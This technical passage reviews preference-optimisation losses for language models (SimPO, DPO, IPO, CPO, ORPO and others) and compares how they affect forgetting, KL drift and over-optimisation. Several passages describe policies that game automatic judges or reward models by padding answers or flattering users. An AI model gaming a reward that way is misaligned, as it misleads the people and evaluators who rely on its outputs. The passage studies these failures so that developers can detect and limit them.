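The three-answer example shows why the source of the training answers could matter. Suppose A and C are correct and B is wrong. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that always give C produces a policy that always answers C, at a divergence of 2.30 nats from the reference model. A developer could instead sample answers from the model and fine-tune on only the correct ones. A and C would then keep their original proportions, with probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18, at a divergence of 0.60 nats. Both policies are always correct, but the second is as close to the reference model as a policy that avoids B can be.

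Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct policy closest to the original model, even without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't tend towards that policy, because it trains the model to match whatever answers the demonstrations contain.

One experiment compared four methods on chemistry questions to find out which part of online training protects old skills. Two of the methods sampled answers from the current policy, and one of those ignored the wrong answers. Both forgot little. The other two were supervised fine-tuning and a version of SimPO that learned from correct and incorrect answers written in advance, and they forgot about as much as each other. The protection therefore came from sampling the policy's own answers, not from learning from mistakes. This version of SimPO took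 its incorrect answers from another model and omitted length normalisation, so the result applies more to offline preference training in general than to the published SimPO recipe.

In the SimPO paper's Instruct setups, the starting model wrote the training answers, so they were already likely before training. Even so, Llama-3-Instruct lost more points in arithmetic than any other model in the main experiments. *Retaining by Doing* reports a similar result. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after supervised fine-tuning on its own correct answers to MMLU questions. It lost 0.3 points with GRPO, which samples new answers at every step.

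The standard description of the two losses would suggest the opposite, that reinforcement learning causes more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the KL divergence from the target distribution to the policy, and reinforcement learning minimises the divergence in the other direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the first uses samples from the target and the second uses samples from the policy. Supervised fine-tuning is usually better at covering the whole target, while reinforcement learning tends to concentrate on part of it.

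*Retaining by Doing* resolves the conflict with a simulation in which bell curves represent skills. The policy's overlap with a curve, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how well it has that skill. If the policy is a single curve, raising its overlap with the new skill by 0.9 reduces its overlap with the old one by 0.64 under the supervised loss and by 0.70 under reinforcement learning. If the policy already has a separate curve for each skill, the same gain reduces overlap with the old skill by 0.12 under the supervised loss and by almost nothing under reinforcement learning.

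Large models may be robust to forgetting because pretraining leaves them with separate behaviours for different kinds of prompts, so training can change one without changing the others. Even in the simulation, however, policies trained with reinforcement learning also began to lose earlier skills when the new skill was very different from anything they already did.

The paper also compares GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05 to GRPO without a penalty. The two had similar gains on the target task and similar losses on other tasks, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. This exception deserves some weight because instruction following was the only task on which the 8-billion-parameter Llama model forgot noticeably under GRPO, losing 3.4 points even with the penalty. It forgot nothing when trained on the other two tasks, so there was no loss for a penalty to prevent.

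Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began with a win rate of 41.6% on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. Its win rate fell to 0.0% after supervised fine-tuning on Countdown puzzles, but was 42.0% after GRPO on the same puzzles. In this case, whether the model kept its ability to chat depended on the training method.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

If low divergence protected old skills, researchers could use divergence to predict forgetting without testing every skill. Shenfeld and colleagues first tested this idea on a small image network. They trained it to recognise digits and items of clothing, then trained it further only on telling odd digits from even ones. Any digit with the right parity counted as a correct answer, so many different policies could score perfectly. They measured forgetting on the clothing images.

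The divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%, so the size of the weight changes alone is a less reliable guide to retention. When the researchers chose correct labels that minimised the divergence, supervised fine-tuning on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because only the labels had changed.

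The measure is KL divergence in the opposite direction from the usual penalty. It averages over answers drawn from the starting model, so it is large when the fine-tuned model no longer gives answers that the starting model gave. In the image experiment, KL divergence in the usual direction explained 93% of the variation.

The relationship was weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence explained 71% of the variation in their experiments. *Retaining by Doing* reports a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and tasks, so divergence explained 27% of the variation. The table shows that paper's results for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with divergence measured on the training task and average loss on other tasks given in percentage points.

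| Method | Instructions: KL | Instructions: loss | MMLU: KL | MMLU: loss | Countdown: KL | Countdown: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, own answers | 52.4 | 6.9 | 39.3 | 34.6 | 796.7 | 25.3 |
| Supervised, answers from a larger model | 61.1 | 26.2 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 70.6 | −0.6 |

Within each task, GRPO had by far the lowest divergence and the least forgetting. Divergence is a much less reliable guide to forgetting when comparing different tasks. GRPO on Countdown reached a divergence of 70.6 with no forgetting, while supervised fine-tuning on instructions reached 61.1 and the model lost 26.2 points. On MMLU, the supervised run with the lower divergence led to more forgetting. Some of this may be noise, since each divergence is an estimate from 100 examples.

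These results make it hard to say what a "reasonably small" divergence implies for SimPO. A developer can use divergence to compare two runs on the same data, but there is no known value below which a model reliably keeps its arithmetic skills. Shenfeld and colleagues caution that nobody has established whether the relationship between divergence and forgetting holds for the largest models.

### Forgetting without over-optimisation, and the reverse

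In *Retaining by Doing*, rewards were based on whether answers were correct, and the supervised runs used only answers that had passed the same check. Training involved no learned preference measure that could be exploited, yet some models lost more than 30 points on other tasks. Severe forgetting can therefore occur without over-optimisation, so Llama's decline on GSM8K does not show that training with SimPO exploited flaws in the preference labels.

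Stable benchmark scores do not rule out over-optimisation. A policy could learn to flatter users or pad its replies and still solve the same maths problems. For example, DPO made Gemma's AlpacaEval 2 answers 28% longer while its GSM8K score rose by 1.1 points. The GSM8K score does not measure whether the extra length helped readers or only raised the judge's ratings.

Human votes are better evidence on this point. Meng and colleagues submitted their Gemma model to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. It ranked 25th, compared with 36th for the original Gemma, so its gains on automatic benchmarks probably did not come entirely from exploiting a reward model or an automatic judge. The votes do not rule out over-optimisation, because a shorter training run might have ranked higher still.

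A simple test could help to distinguish over-optimisation from forgetting in the Llama model. Researchers could have ArmoRM, the reward model that labelled the training pairs, score the model's GSM8K solutions from before and after preference training. If the scores rose while accuracy fell, the model would have learned to write wrong solutions that ArmoRM prefers. If the scores fell along with accuracy, forgetting would be the more likely explanation.

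## Margins, length normalisation and supervised loss terms

When a policy is trained without a KL penalty, other parts of the loss may keep it stable. SimPO's loss includes a target margin and normalises for answer length, and several related methods add a supervised loss on the preferred answers. If a run with a low learning rate, varied prompts and a capable model becomes unstable when one of these parts is removed, then those three factors were not enough on their own.

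### The reference model as a margin for each pair

DPO's loss depends on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Grouping the terms of that difference by model gives

$$s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - m, \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The reference model is frozen, so $m$ is a constant for each pair. As Meng and colleagues point out, $m$ has the same place in the DPO loss as the target margin $\gamma$ has in SimPO's. Apart from the division by length, the two losses differ only in how they set the margin. SimPO uses one value for all pairs, while DPO's margin is large when the reference model already favours the preferred answer and negative when it favours the rejected one.

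The three-answer example shows how this affects drift. Suppose $\beta = 2$ for both methods, SimPO's target margin is 1.6, and training on a single pair continues until the gradient from that pair has fallen to 10% of its maximum. Each answer is one token long and has its own logit. The table shows how far the log ratio of the pair's two answers has moved by then, and the resulting KL divergence in nats.

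| Preference | Movement, DPO | Movement, SimPO | KL, DPO | KL, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C over A (0.10 against 0.45) | 1.10 | 3.40 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| A over B (0.45 against 0.45) | 1.10 | 1.90 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| A over C (0.45 against 0.10) | 1.10 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

DPO moves every pair by the same amount from its starting point, whereas SimPO moves every pair to the same end point. Most of SimPO's drift therefore comes from labels that contradict the starting model. That drift is wasteful if those labels are mistakes, but useful if they are right and the starting model is weak. No single value of $\gamma$ can make SimPO match DPO, because the three pairs would need margins of about −3, 0 and 3.

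DPO restrains the policy much less at the values of $\beta$ that developers use. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log ratio has to move by 22 nats before the gradient weight falls to 10% of its maximum, and with $\beta = 0.01$ it has to move by 220.

### How much the reference margins vary

If the reference margins hardly varied between pairs, a fixed margin could replace the reference model with little effect. When Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia-1B with DPO on Reddit summaries, the log ratio $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x))$ stayed within a "relatively narrow range". They suggest that in offline training the reference model may mainly supply a bounded margin instead of strongly controlling the policy's distribution.

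However, their plot shows batch averages, which hide most of the variation between pairs. In a batch of 64 independent pairs, the standard deviation of the average is an eighth of that of the individual values. Pairs could therefore still differ widely when the averages fall in a narrow range, and a fixed margin cannot reproduce those differences. Summaries of at most a few dozen tokens also leave less room for variation than chat answers of several hundred tokens.

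Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that a fixed margin lacks this adaptivity. They suggest that a reference model may set smaller margins for easy examples and larger ones for hard examples. The formula for $m$ does the opposite if "easy" means that the reference model already ranks the pair correctly. DPO therefore doesn't require the policy to fully overturn the reference model's ranking on hard pairs.

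### Target margins that are too large

SimPO's push on a pair falls to half its maximum strength when the gap in average log-probability reaches $\gamma/\beta$. With $\beta = 2$, raising the margin $\gamma$ from 1.6 to 4 moves this point from 0.8 to 2 nats per token. If labellers preferred C to A in the example above, the policy's divergence at the 10% threshold would be 0.40 nats with no margin, 0.66 with a margin of 1.6 and 1.07 with a margin of 4.

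In long answers, a policy can't reach a large gap by improving the preferred answer alone. Suppose both answers start with an average log-probability of −1 per token. The preferred answer can gain at most 1, and in practice far less, because text is never fully predictable. Most of a gap of 2 therefore has to come from making the rejected answer less probable. The two answers usually share words and phrasing, so this tends to make the preferred answer less probable too, which is called likelihood displacement. The policy might end up with averages of −1.5 for the preferred answer and −3.5 for the rejected one.

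Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback's diverse prompts with different margins, and their results fit this reasoning. As the margin grew, the policy ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose at first and then fell. That fall in answer quality while ranking accuracy improved is over-optimisation in the sense used here. Preferred answers also became less probable, which they warn can eventually lead to degeneration.

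Çağatan and Akgün's smaller model showed the same sensitivity, with larger margins worsening its over-optimisation at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. They also list the target margin among the implicit stabilisers that may replace a reference model. The gradient suggests that the margin is less protective than this implies, because a positive margin makes the loss push every pair apart for longer. A policy trained without one should therefore drift less. The margin may still improve the answers, but it seems unlikely to keep them close to the starting model's.

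### SimPO without a margin or length normalisation

Meng and colleagues also removed each of the two terms from SimPO's loss and added each to DPO's. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, in per cent.

| Version | Mistral-Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-Base, Arena-Hard | Mistral-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
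| Starting model | 8.4 | 1.3 | 17.1 | 12.6 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| SimPO, no margin | 16.8 | 11.7 | 30.9 | 20.5 |
| SimPO, no length normalisation | 11.9 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 16.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| DPO with a fixed margin | 15.2 | 10.3 | 23.0 | 14.7 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 15.2 | 21.7 | 15.6 |

Removing the margin from SimPO lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.7 points in the Base setup and 1.2 in the Instruct setup. The smaller drop in the Instruct setup is unsurprising, because the best margin there was only 0.3, compared with 1.6 in the Base setup. Even without a margin, SimPO beat DPO in both setups.

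Length normalisation mattered much more. Without it, an answer's score is $\beta$ times its total log-probability, which falls with every extra token. Suppose the policy gives each token an average log-probability of −1, and labellers prefer a 300-token answer to a 200-token one. The totals are −300 and −200, so the preferred answer starts 100 nats behind and the pair has its full effect on the policy. If labellers had preferred the shorter answer, it would start 100 nats ahead and the pair would have almost no effect. The policy therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the longer answer won, which makes long text more probable in general.

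Measurements on the trained models support this account. When SimPO was trained without length normalisation, a preferred answer that was shorter than the rejected one had the lower average log-probability. On held-out data, the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 without length normalisation and 0.34 with it. The correlation for DPO was 0.59, because subtracting the reference model's log-probability cancels much of the effect of length.

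The model trained without length normalisation produced long, repetitive text. In the Base setup, its AlpacaEval 2 answers were 26% longer than SimPO's. In the Instruct setup, they were 6% shorter, yet the win rate still fell by 13.0 points, so verbosity can't be the whole explanation. The scale of the scores may also have contributed, because removing length normalisation multiplies each score by the answer's length. To keep the loss equally sensitive, $\beta$ would have to be several hundred times smaller.

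With the same data and model, one change to the loss was enough to cause degeneration. This is the clearest evidence that the three factors do not suffice. Meng and colleagues report win rates and lengths for these versions but not KL divergence, so length normalisation may have reduced the drift or allowed just as much drift in a less harmful direction.

In the DPO rows, length normalisation brought DPO to within half a point of SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 in the Base setup, where the preference data have a strong length bias. Most of SimPO's lead over DPO in that setup seems to come from the division by length, not from the missing reference model. In the Instruct setup, where preferred and rejected answers have similar lengths, length normalisation made DPO worse. Adding a fixed margin never helped DPO noticeably, probably because the reference model already supplies a margin for each pair.

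### The supervised loss in CPO and ORPO

Neither the margin nor length normalisation stops preferred answers from becoming less probable. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), a method known for its results in machine translation, adds a term that does:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

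The last term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer, weighted by $\lambda$. CPO has no reference model, target margin or length normalisation.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) gives the supervised loss full weight and applies $\lambda$ to the preference term instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_w}{1 - p_w} - \log \frac{p_l}{1 - p_l}\right)$$

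Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the geometric means of the token probabilities in the two answers. The preference term compares their odds. Developers can use ORPO directly on a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning first, although Meng and colleagues started it from the same fine-tuned models as the other methods.

In the earlier "warmth" example, training on "A beats B" eventually gave C nearly all the probability. Adding a supervised loss on A changes that end point, by an amount that depends on the loss's weight. With DPO at $\beta = 1$ and a supervised weight of 1, the combined loss is lowest when A has a probability of 49% and C has 37%, at a divergence of 0.36 nats. Once training reaches that minimum, further training changes nothing, as with a KL penalty. With a weight of only 0.1, C still ends up with 73% and the divergence is 1.24 nats.

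Unlike a KL penalty, a supervised loss pulls the policy towards the preferred answers in the data, even if they are far from what the starting model would write. In the Instruct setups, the starting model wrote those answers, so they are close to what it already does. But if the data always gave C as the preferred answer, the supervised loss would drive the policy to answer only C. A supervised loss protects more directly against good answers becoming less likely than against drift from the starting model.

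Meng and colleagues added a supervised loss term to SimPO and tested it on Llama-3-Instruct, with preference labels from ArmoRM. They compared the result with CPO and ORPO on the same data. The GSM8K prompts included five worked examples.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 68.7 |
| SimPO | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| SimPO with supervised loss | 41.4 | 64.1 |
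| CPO | 34.1 | 67.8 |
| ORPO | 38.1 | 66.7 |

Adding the supervised loss recovered 8.4 of the 13.0 points that SimPO had lost in arithmetic, but lost 12.3 of the 27.7 points that SimPO had gained in chat. With the same starting model, the lower learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ gave a better compromise, though arithmetic was tested on a version of GSM8K without worked examples. Meng and colleagues report only one result for the supervised loss, so giving it a smaller weight might have worked better.

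Results from other models make the supervised loss look like a less dependable protection. On Mistral-Base, ORPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 28.1% to 42.2%, and CPO raised it to 33.1%. But RRHF, which also combines a ranking loss with a supervised one, reduced it to 4.8%. On Mistral-Instruct, both CPO and ORPO made the model somewhat worse at arithmetic. CPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 48% longer than SimPO's in that setup, so the supervised loss did not prevent the policy from exploiting length.

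### The supervised loss as an adversarial regulariser

Meng and colleagues describe the supervised loss as a way to prevent reward hacking. Liu, Lu and colleagues made a theoretical case for this in 2024, in a paper subtitled "Your SFT Loss Is Implicitly an Adversarial Regularizer". The idea is to choose a policy that does well even under the least favourable reward that still fits the preference data. Let $q$ be the distribution of preferred answers and $\mathcal{L}(r)$ the Bradley–Terry loss of a reward $r$ on the data. For a given prompt, the problem is

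$$\max_\pi \min_r\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathcal{L}(r)$$

The inner minimisation searches for a reward that scores the policy's answers below the preferred ones. The last term keeps that reward reasonably consistent with the labels, and $\eta$ sets how strictly. An answer that never appears in the data gets a low reward because no label contradicts that score, so training does not push the policy towards it.

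If the order of the maximum and minimum can be swapped, the best policy for each reward is the reweighted reference model that solves the ordinary penalised objective. Its maximum value is $\beta \log Z(x)$. Writing the reward in terms of that policy, as in DPO's derivation, produces another $\beta \log Z(x)$ with the opposite sign, and the two cancel. After multiplication by $\eta$, what remains to be minimised is

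$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

plus a constant. The second term is the supervised loss on preferred answers, so adding it to DPO amounts to planning for the worst plausible reward.

The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is among the candidates. Swapping the maximum and minimum requires a convex set of rewards and a policy that can represent any distribution, but a neural network's weights limit which distributions it can represent. The data must also cover at least one good policy, or caution will rule out good answers along with bad ones. Because the original problem includes a KL penalty, the derivation supports using a supervised loss alongside DPO's reference model. It gives less support for using the loss in place of the reference model, as CPO and ORPO do.

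### Evidence that the supervised loss can reduce quality

Guarding against the worst case lowers performance when the preference labels are good. In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained two models on answers the models had generated to UltraFeedback prompts, and found that supervised terms generally made the results worse. The preference labels came from ArmoRM and from two Llama models of different sizes that compared answers in pairs. They tested DPO, SimPO, SimPO with a length-normalised supervised loss (which they call CPO), and DPOP, a version of DPO that penalises the model for giving the preferred answer a lower probability than the reference model does. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in per cent. The judge was Mixtral-8x7B, so the figures aren't comparable with those of Meng and colleagues.

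| Model and source of labels | SimPO | SimPO with supervised loss | DPO | DPOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ArmoRM | 65.2 | 55.7 | 58.1 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8B judge | 66.8 | 82.9 | 72.9 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 70B judge | 85.3 | 79.7 | 73.1 | 54.2 |
| Mistral-7B, ArmoRM | 49.9 | 28.8 | 38.1 | 28.7 |
| Mistral-7B, 8B judge | 57.4 | 47.4 | 60.3 | 42.0 |
| Mistral-7B, 70B judge | 61.1 | 48.6 | 67.8 | 41.3 |

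The supervised loss lowered SimPO's score in five of the six comparisons, although one of those five took the SimPO score from a publicly released model instead of a matching run. In the sixth, the loss raised the score by 16 points, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the data or on tuning. DPOP did worse than DPO every time, and with Llama it improved on the starting model's 47.6% by at most 7 points.

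Chen and colleagues explain this by tracking the probability of preferred answers during training. As that probability fell, the win rate first rose and later declined, so a term that prevents any fall also blocks the early improvement. This makes sense here because the preferred answer is only the best of five samples, and some of the probability it loses may go to better answers. That would be a benign form of likelihood displacement.

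Their alternative allows the fall up to a set budget $\delta$ and penalises only what exceeds it. For DPO, the added term is

$$\lambda \max\!\left(0,\ \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \delta\right)$$

The version for SimPO needs no reference model, because it applies the limit to the preferred answer's average log-probability. On Llama with labels from the larger judge, it scored 85.9%, against 85.3% for plain SimPO. The average log-probability of preferred answers ended at about −2.03, compared with −2.47 for plain SimPO. The benefit was less clear on Mistral, where the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 3.9 points but the Arena-Hard score fell by 7.7.

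These experiments don't refute the theoretical argument, which is about protection against badly wrong rewards. Chen and colleagues measured chat quality under labels that were probably good and did not test arithmetic, where the supervised loss had helped SimPO most. They also used learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $8 \times 10^{-6}$, all at or above the top of the range that Meng and colleagues searched. SimPO still improved chat quality considerably at those rates, so it doesn't always need a very low learning rate to do so.

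### Separate tests of each term in SLIME

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, trained models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback without a reference model. They combined a supervised loss with two other restraints and tested each individually. One restraint is a penalty for making the tokens of rejected answers too improbable, because these answers are mostly ordinary, grammatical text that a model should still be able to produce. With the default settings and before weighting, the penalty is about 0.14 for a token with a probability of 50% and about 21 for one with a probability of 1%.

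The third component is a different kind of margin. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in average log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers. The preference part of the loss is proportional to

$$\max(0,\ m_h - \Delta)\;\sigma\big(-\kappa(\Delta - m_s)\big)$$

with a hard margin $m_h$ of 1.5, a soft margin $m_s$ of 1 and a steepness $\kappa$ of 2.5. Once the gap reaches the hard margin, this part is exactly zero and the pair stops pushing the two answers apart. SimPO's push only fades, so a hard margin restrains the policy in a way that SimPO's target margin does not.

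Afanasyev and Iov trained Gemma3-4B with each component removed in turn. MT-Bench rates answers from 1 to 10, and the Arena-Hard figures are win rates against Google's instruction-tuned version of the model.

| Version | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete loss | 6.15 | 13.1 |
| No supervised loss | 5.21 | 11.1 |
| No penalty on rejected tokens | 5.74 | 12.1 |
| No soft margin | 5.80 | 11.2 |
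| No hard margin | 5.90 | 12.4 |

The supervised loss mattered most here, and it improved chat performance, in contrast to the Llama results. The difference may be due to the models used. Afanasyev and Iov started from pretrained models and gave them only brief supervised fine-tuning, so the models still had a lot to learn from good answers. The evidence is modest because the Arena-Hard scores have error margins of about ±1 point, and Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench separates methods poorly.

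In the same experiments, plain SimPO lowered Gemma3-4B's Arena-Hard score from 7.6% to 0.7% and Qwen3-4B's from 32.1% to 25.8%. The learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and the data came from UltraFeedback, so two of the three factors were present. DPO raised both scores at the same learning rate. But Afanasyev and Iov used a single SimPO configuration, with a target margin of 0.2, for all three models, and they trained only the output layer and small sets of added weights. Since SimPO is sensitive to its settings, the failure may reflect poor tuning more than the absence of a reference model or a supervised loss.

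## Over-optimisation in DPO despite its reference model

Several groups have found that DPO policies can get worse as training continues, even though DPO keeps the reference model that SimPO leaves out. This suggests that the reference model is not a substitute for an explicit penalty. Part of the reason is how DPO's loss treats a pair whose labels all agree.

### Pairs with unanimous labels

For a given pair, let $h$ be how far training has widened the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected answer:

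$$h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

DPO's loss on the pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$, and its slope is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. The slope is negative for every $h$, so widening the gap $h$ always lowers the loss. The minimum lies at infinity, where the rejected answer has probability zero. Changing $\beta$ changes how quickly the slope flattens but doesn't move the minimum.

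*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains DPO's over-optimisation through the Bradley–Terry model. If people always prefer one answer, the model can reproduce their choices only with an infinite difference in reward, which outweighs a KL penalty of any strength. The problem also affects pairs on which people disagree, because datasets contain so few labels per pair. If 80% of people prefer A to B and developers ask three people, all three choose A about half the time. When developers ask only one person, as is common, the result is always unanimous.

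Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) show in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that when a dataset has one label per pair, the policies that minimise DPO's loss are completely independent of the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. They attribute any remaining resemblance to the reference model to implicit constraints such as early stopping. On such data, DPO therefore depends on limited training to stay near its starting point, as SimPO does.

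In practice, the gap grows slowly. With plain gradient descent on a pair whose answers have their own logits, doubling the number of steps eventually adds only about $0.69/\beta$ nats to $h$. This is 6.9 nats when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 69 nats when it is 0.01, so $\beta$ still strongly affects how large $h$ is after a fixed number of steps.

RLHF with a separate reward model is less prone to this problem. In theory, a reward model trained on unanimous labels should also learn infinite reward differences, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that in practice it underfits and its rewards stay finite. If A's reward is 3 higher than B's, the optimum of the penalised objective shifts their log ratio by $3/\beta$ nats from its value under the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses the regularisation that comes from underfitting one.

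### IPO's bounded target

The remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose is identity preference optimisation (IPO). Its objective replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with the probability that an answer beats one from a fixed policy, and it keeps the KL penalty. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the reward can no longer overwhelm the penalty. The resulting offline loss on a pair is

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

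This loss is lowest when the gap has widened by $1/(2\beta)$, and it rises if training widens the gap further. The table shows the gap that minimises each loss when one pair has many labels.

| Labels preferring A to B | Best $h$, DPO | Best $h$, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0.41/\beta$ | $0.10/\beta$ |
| 80% | $1.39/\beta$ | $0.30/\beta$ |
| 99% | $4.60/\beta$ | $0.49/\beta$ |
| 100% | infinite | $0.50/\beta$ |

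Suppose the data for the three-answer example contain only the preference for A over B, each answer has its own logit, and $\beta = 1$. As DPO training continues indefinitely, the probability of A approaches 1 and the divergence from the reference model approaches 0.80 nats. IPO stops at probabilities of about 0.56, 0.34 and 0.10 for A, B and C, at a divergence of 0.03 nats.

The bounded target also limits what the policy can learn. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks a pair wrongly if the reference model favoured the rejected answer by more than $1/(2\beta)$ nats. If labellers prefer C to A but the reference model favours A by 1.5 nats, IPO with $\beta = 1$ corrects only 0.5 nats, and the policy still gives A more often than C. Reversing the order would require a $\beta$ below about 0.33.

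### Win rate against KL divergence

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested how these losses behave in language models. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, then trained them on 92,000 preference pairs using DPO, IPO or SLiC, a method whose loss on a pair falls to zero once $\beta h$ reaches 1. For each combination of loss and model size, they tried seven values of $\beta$ to produce different amounts of drift. GPT-4 Turbo judged the policies' summaries of 256 held-out posts against the summaries in the dataset.

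With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Most runs with a small $\beta$ did best after about a quarter of a single pass through the data, then their win rates declined while the divergence kept growing. Rafailov and colleagues evaluated only a few checkpoints in each run, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

These runs had a low learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, in the middle of the range that Meng and colleagues recommend for SimPO. With batches of 128 pairs, a quarter of the data takes about 180 steps, of which the first 150 were a warm-up. The learning rates over those 180 steps add up to about 0.00005, which is less than in a full SimPO run at $3 \times 10^{-7}$. A low rate, a single pass and a reference model were therefore not enough to prevent over-optimisation. The other two factors in the SimPO paper were largely missing, since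 the data covered one task and the Pythia models were fairly weak.

The 1B model drifted much further than the larger models at the same values of $\beta$ and over-optimised almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. IPO generally kept the divergence lower than the other losses did, as its derivation predicts, but the smaller models still got worse with it. SLiC's results resembled DPO's even though SLiC stops pushing a pair apart at a finite gap, so such a limit is evidently not enough to protect quality.

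To describe the curves, Rafailov and colleagues used a formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to online training, with the win rate in place of the gold reward:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

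Developers usually monitor the loss and the share of pairs that the policy's implied reward ranks correctly. Within each model size, neither had a clear relationship with the win rate, so they were of little use for detecting the decline. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO on the 2.8B model, the policy still over-optimised, and the penalty may have made the problem worse. Longer summaries can therefore explain only part of the decline.

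A smaller experiment with Gemma-2-2B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues showed the same pattern for DPO and SLiC, which is some evidence that the pattern is not specific to summarisation with Pythia. Both experiments relied on an automatic judge to measure "true quality". The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, so the results cannot show whether the improvement with size continues in larger models.

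### Why the restraint acts only near the stored answers

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace DPO's weak restraint to the answers on which the code computes the loss. When $\beta h$ is small, the loss is approximately

$$-\log \sigma(\beta h) \approx 0.69 - \frac{\beta h}{2} + \frac{\beta^2 h^2}{8}$$

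The term in $h$ widens the gap, and the term in $h^2$ resists. To see when the resistance amounts to a KL penalty, let $\ell(y) = \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ and take two answers drawn independently from the same distribution. The average gradient of $\frac{1}{2}h^2$ is then

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y)\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

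The last average is zero when the answers come from the current policy, and the rest is then exactly twice the gradient of the KL divergence. If the answers come from the reference model, as in offline training, the last average is usually not zero. The second term then lowers the probability of the stored answers, including the preferred ones, and does so more strongly the further the policy is from the reference model.

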